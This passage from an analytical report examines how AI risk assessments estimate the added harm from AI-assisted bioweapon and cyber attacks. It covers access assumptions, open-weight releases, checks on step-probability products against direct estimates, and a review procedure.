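The share who would try in a year corresponds to the number of attempts per actor in the ransomware calculation. Righetti estimates the first four parameters separately for people with a laboratory-biology PhD, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and others.

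He then supposes that, in a randomised trial, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that a panel of experts judges the attack plans it helps to produce satisfactory. Under those conditions, his estimate of the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, the median of which rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. GovAI's web summary of the report gives these lower figures as the author's conclusion. Righetti's 90% range for his 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals his central estimate without the AI capability.

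The rise depends on a model having the capability, and Righetti doesn't claim that any model had it. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with models from mid-2025 and found no measurable gain in completing the trial's core laboratory tasks.

His model has no parameter for access. He states his results "absent further mitigations" and applies the gain in skill to all of the roughly 20 million science and engineering graduates. In effect, he assumes that everyone who might want the AI's help can get it.

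The shortcut doesn't work once access is included, because the gain differs so much between the types of people. Among biology PhDs, the share who could make a virus doubles, from about 20% to 40%, and the share who would try stays the same. Among the graduates, the share who could make one rises from about 1% to 11% and the share who would try doubles, so their contribution to the risk becomes about 22 times as large.

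The PhDs contribute at most about a sixth of the rise. Even if they accounted for the whole baseline of 0.15%, doubling it would add only 0.15 percentage points, while the total rises by about 0.9 points. The rest must come from people with less training, whom safeguards are more likely to stop.

If, for illustration, the PhDs have a 0.60 chance of access and everyone else has a 0.05 chance, the rise is at most 0.6 · 0.15 + 0.05 · 0.75 = 0.13 points instead of 0.9. Because the PhDs are a tiny part of the population, average access is about 0.05, and the shortcut would give only 0.045 points. In this example, safeguards that keep out nearly everyone would remove most of the added risk, but the remaining risk would be up to three times the shortcut's estimate.

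Whether actors gain access separately or through one leak makes almost no difference here. It mattered for the 50 actors because full access would have led to about ten successes. In this case, the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 1% even under full access, so two in one year are very unlikely, and the chance of at least one is almost equal to the expected number.

Righetti puts the rise at about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which he equates to roughly $100 billion. He says this would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's risk framework. Jackson and colleagues found in their report for the University of California, Berkeley, that most companies' cyber thresholds instead name a capability that a model must not reach without extra protection. These thresholds do not depend on how well a model is guarded, but comparing a model with a threshold in expected deaths or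 dollars requires an estimate of access.

### A worm that anyone could build

A worm is malware that spreads from one computer to another by itself. The two worst so far, WannaCry and NotPetya, both struck in 2017. Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Worst-case versions of the same attacks could plausibly have caused about $100 billion.

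Halstead and Righetti argue that the step holding attackers back is developing what they call an elite exploit, which takes control of widely used software without any action by the victim. Both worms of 2017 relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and someone else had leaked. The attacks came within two months of the leak. The leak is a real case of common access, in which one event gave every capable group the hardest part of an attack at the same time.

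Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters, with 17 to 21 respondents per round. Respondents compared a world without further AI progress with one in which a model lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time effort. With that capability widely available, their median estimate of the chance that some worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was about three times as high. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

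By default, the study assumes that the developer releases the model's weights with no safeguards. Since access then comes to everyone or to no one, the shortcut is valid whatever the differences in skill. To illustrate, let the yearly probability of such an attack be 5% without the model and 15% with it, and let there be a 20% chance that someone releases a model of this kind:

5% + 0.20 · (15% − 5%) = 7%

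This applies to a release on the first day of the year. If the release came halfway through and attackers then needed three months to develop an exploit, only a quarter of the year would remain, and the figure would be about 5.5%.

The shortcut no longer works for a closed model with safeguards. Respondents expected the safeguards to hinder mainly lower-skilled attackers, while more sophisticated ones would get around them. The median respondent still expected less risk from such a model than from open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much less. Respondents also estimated the risk if vetted defenders got the model four months before an open release. The median estimates were again lower, though several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough.

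The survey's timing estimates are already dated. The median expert expected AI to reach the stated capability in 2031, and the median forecaster expected 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. After the progress of Claude Mythos, they find it hard to rule out that a model at its level, released openly and without safeguards, would qualify. If so, we still need to estimate the probability and date of such a release. For cyberattacks, open models have recently trailed closed ones by months rather than years.

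### What each estimate leaves to the reader

| Estimate | Access assumed | Baseline | What the reader must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues: yearly harm rises in seven of nine cyber scenarios | Complete, for every attacker | Attackers get little or no help from AI | Chance of access for each type of attacker; a newer baseline if attackers already use capable AI |
| Righetti: yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% (reviewers: 0.1% to 0.6%) | In effect complete, with no further mitigations | AI lacks the stated capability | Chance that a model has the capability; access by level of training; effect of other controls |
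| Halstead and Righetti: chance of a $10 billion worm attack roughly triples | Open weights, no safeguards | No AI progress after the survey | Chance and date of an open release; for a closed model, access by level of skill |

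## Checking the product against a direct estimate

A product of many estimates can be badly wrong without looking wrong. An assessor can catch some errors by comparing the product with a separate estimate for the whole attack, such as one from a test or an expert's overall judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which estimates the yearly harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, gives both 0.084 and 0.60 as the chance of taking over a company's network.

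### Where the two figures come from

The lower figure is a product of step probabilities:

| Step | Chance of success at this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Execution | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Lateral movement | 0.65 | 0.137 |
| Collection | 0.90 | 0.123 |
| Exfiltration | 0.85 | 0.104 |
| Impact | 0.80 | 0.084 |

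The paper takes these values from SaferAI's model of ransomware against smaller companies. SaferAI's path also includes a discovery step and a command-and-control step, which lower the product to SaferAI's baseline of 0.064.

The higher figure, 0.60, comes from AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. According to the paper, both figures estimate the rate at which attackers complete the full chain, and the sevenfold gap between them is an open modelling question. The paper's harm totals use the higher figure.

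The paper's assumed success rate for attacks of this kind without AI, 0.50, makes the problem worse. The paper sets its baseline values so that damage from ten kinds of attack adds up to $500 billion a year, an outside estimate of the world's cybercrime damage. With 0.084 in place of 0.50, this kind would contribute $17 billion instead of $100 billion, and other values would have to rise to make up the difference. The choice of baseline also changes the uplift. A success rate of 0.60 with AI is an increase of 0.10 over a baseline of 0.50, but of about 0.52 over a baseline of 0.084.

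### What could explain the gap

The two figures assume different amounts of AI assistance. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give three of the borrowed values (execution, privilege escalation and collection) as estimates for attackers who make little or no use of AI. The range result is for one of the strongest models of spring 2026. In the main equation's terms, 0.084 resembles p0 and 0.60 resembles p1, so there is no reason to expect them to match. The actors also differ, but that difference is hard to separate from the difference in AI assistance, because on the range the model carries out the attack itself instead of helping criminals do it.

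The attacks also start at different points. Every model in the range is given the same way into the network, while the product includes a 0.60 chance of getting in. Without that step, the product rises to 0.139. If the range has no counterpart to the impact step, in which the criminals encrypt the victim's files, removing that step too raises the product to 0.174 and leaves a gap of about 3.4-fold.

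Defences probably explain part of the remaining gap. To get from 0.174 to 0.60 with collection and exfiltration unchanged, the attacker would have to succeed about 92% of the time at each of the other three steps: execution, privilege escalation and lateral movement. Murray and colleagues put execution at 50% partly because of antivirus software and security alerts, although they note that a small company's staff may not act on an alert in time. AISI's range has nobody to act on alerts. The published figures can't separate the effect of missing defenders from that of the model's ability, but running the same model against the same network with and without defenders would help.

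Neglected dependence between the steps can't explain the whole gap. The paper defines each step's probability as conditional on success at all the earlier ones, which would make the product exact, but it also says that it neglects correlation between stages. If the values are instead averages over all attackers, dependence could raise the true probability to at most 0.50, because an attack can't succeed more often than its hardest step, execution, which succeeds half the time.

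*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* looks most closely at whether the gap arises because ransomware and network takeover have different bottlenecks. It varies the probability of lateral movement from 0.50 to 0.80 and of exfiltration from 0.70 to 0.95, because those steps hold models back most in the cyber range. The product only moves between about 0.05 and 0.12, so different bottlenecks are unlikely to explain the gap. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since the 95% interval for 6 successes in 10 starts at 31%.

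The paper therefore supports two of the explanations, the different starting point and the different type of attack, and SaferAI's papers add the difference in AI assistance. Because of these differences, the two figures don't measure the same quantity. Either figure could still be right for its own conditions, but the gap makes 0.60 doubtful as a success rate for attacks on real, defended companies. Replacing 0.60 with 0.084 in the harm calculation would lower the extra harm from large-company ransomware and data theft from $18 billion a year to about $2.5 billion. The total would fall by a smaller share, from $68 billion to $52 billion, because most of it comes from simpler attacks such as phishing.

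### Asking experts for the final answer

If a direct estimate is good enough to check the product, the product may be unnecessary. One objection to SaferAI's approach is that experts would do better if they saw a full description of the model and estimated the yearly damage directly. They could then allow for effects that a fixed multiplication leaves out. More criminals may attempt an attack once it becomes profitable, defenders may spend more as their losses grow, and companies may use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses. Any of these could change the total more than a better estimate for lateral movement would.

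The objection also applies to agreement among experts. If they accept every number in a model but would give very different overall probabilities, they must disagree about the model's structure, which the organisers chose, and their agreement on the steps hides this more important disagreement.

SaferAI defends splitting the probability because it shows where experts disagree. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues argue that publishing detailed numbers lets experts find their disagreements and improve the estimates together, which a qualitative assessment doesn't allow. Experts who are asked only for the total probability may also each imagine a different attack.

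Suppose two experts each estimate a 5% chance that an actor will succeed, with AI help, at an attack nobody can complete unaided. One thinks 10% of actors have access and half of those succeed, while the other thinks half have access and 10% of those succeed. If the model's weights leaked and everyone had access, the first would expect a success rate of 50% and the second 10%. This difference would matter a great deal to anyone guarding the weights, but it can't be seen from the totals alone.

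The objection shows that a product can omit something important and that agreement on its inputs doesn't validate the total. But direct estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, because an expert who gives one may forget the same effects. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, forecasters predicted the overall result for people without AI more accurately than the planners, who had calculated it from separate tasks, but the forecasters greatly overestimated the benefit of AI. This was only one trial, and different people made the two kinds of forecast, so it can't settle which method is more accurate.

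SaferAI's reply establishes that a breakdown is useful for diagnosis, but a breakdown can show exactly where two experts disagree and still give the wrong total. This is a good reason to also estimate the total directly, and to keep the two estimates independent until comparing them.

### Three altered estimates

Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would notice wrong numbers in one of their baseline models. They altered three of the twelve probabilities he had to assess, rewrote the reasons to fit, and warned him that the scenario might contain false values.

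| Step | Original | Altered | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collection | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

He objected to all three changes, each time arguing for a value closer to the original. Someone who saw only the product might have missed the changes, because they partly cancel out. The original values multiply to 0.315 and the altered ones to 0.191, which is a much less striking difference than the one at collection. This supports reviewing the steps as well as the total.

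One reviewer caught all three altered values among the twelve, which is limited evidence for Murray and colleagues' conclusion that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. They don't report how many of the nine genuine values he also disputed. A reviewer who disputed three values at random would have a 1 in 220 chance of finding all the altered ones, but one who disputed six would have a 1 in 11 chance. Even a reviewer who notices only 37% of such errors would catch all three about one time in twenty.

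The warning probably made him more alert than usual, and the changes were large, between 20 and 65 percentage points. The test measured agreement with SaferAI's original estimates, which could themselves be wrong. Murray and colleagues had marked the source material for all three as weak. All the values described attackers without AI. A wrong figure for *a* or p1 may be harder to spot because reviewers have less experience to compare it with.

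### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can combine these checks in five steps:

1. Write down the actor, target, defences, starting point, end point, deadline and AI assistance. Estimate the chance of completing the whole path, with a range, before seeing the product. Anyone who has seen the product will tend to stay close to it.
2. Compare the two figures and their ranges.
3. Trace any large gap to a condition that differs between them, or to a route or step that one of them leaves out.
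4. Vary *a* and p1 across their plausible ranges and see which changes the result more.
5. Compare the model's predictions with observed incidents.

For the third step, suppose the product is 0.10 and the reviewer's direct estimate is 0.20. The reviewer explains that groups sometimes bribe an employee, which the attack path doesn't include. If bribery would succeed 11% of the time, independently of the original path, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.90 · 0.89 ≈ 0.20, which matches the direct estimate. If the reviewer can't name a condition or route that explains the difference, the direct estimate may need correcting instead.

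### Which term to study next

The malware pilot provides numbers for the fourth step. For a model that could solve the hardest exercise, one group of experts put p1 at 0.38 on average and the other at 0.72, against a baseline of 0.25. Suppose the plausible range for *a* is 0.20 to 0.50. The uplift, a · (p1 − p0), is then:

| | p1 = 0.38 | p1 = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.20 | 0.026 | 0.094 |
| a = 0.50 | 0.065 | 0.235 |

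Uplift depends on how far p1 exceeds the baseline. That difference ranges from 0.13 to 0.47, a factor of 3.6, while the highest value for access is 2.5 times the lowest. The difference is therefore more uncertain than access, even though p1 itself varies only by a factor of 1.9, so **the next study should measure success given access**.

The case is even clearer if the developer will accept an uplift of at most 0.08. The uplift is then acceptable for every value of *a* in the range if p1 turns out to be 0.38, and unacceptable for every value if p1 is 0.72. Learning that *a* is 0.20 or 0.50 would not settle the decision.

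For a restricted release, access may be the better thing to study next. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives each type of release an exposure figure, which is the extra harm from AI divided by what it would be under ordinary public access. For attackers in the middle of the paper's scale, the figure is 0.55 for a public service with additional safety filters and 0.009 for a service open only to vetted customers, about 60 times lower. At these values, vetting reduces the extra harm from all attackers to $0.32 billion a year, below the paper's reference level of $1 billion. But the paper assumes the exposure figures without measurements to support them, and if the true values were all a little over three times as high, the harm would exceed the reference level. A developer relying on vetting should therefore find out how often criminals get through it.

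Varying one term at a time works here because the example concerns one type of actor. If skill affects both access and success, the assessor should vary them together for each type of actor. In their nine cyber models, Murray and colleagues found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage contributed similarly to the uncertainty in yearly harm. Those models assume complete access, so the analysis can't show how much uncertainty *a* would add.

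### Comparing predictions with incidents

SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against smaller companies implies 10 · 200 · 0.064 = 128 successful attacks a year. A reviewer can compare that with reported cases, allowing for unreported attacks, but should first check whether those cases were already inputs to the model. In one calculation of how often a group attacks, Murray and colleagues divided past successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%, which gave 350 attempts a year. A model built on that figure would reproduce the past successes even if the 10% was wrong. They settled on 200 attempts, relying more on how much work a group can do, so the comparison is still partly independent.

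Predictions made in advance are a better test. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions for uplift studies before the results are known. They also say that yearly figures showing no effect would be significant evidence against a model that predicted a tenfold rise in damage. One of their own models predicts that attacks involving both data theft and encryption will increase substantially per group once AI can do every task in BountyBench. They expect the increase to be large enough for firms that track cyberattacks to notice.

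Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because AI models and attackers' methods are changing at the same time. Murray and colleagues advise anyone attempting such a comparison to record what the best open-weight and closed models could do at each point. A smaller rise than predicted could mean that p1 was too high, or that few attackers had the access assumed for all of them. To tell these apart, investigators would need to know which attackers had used an AI model, including those whose attacks failed.
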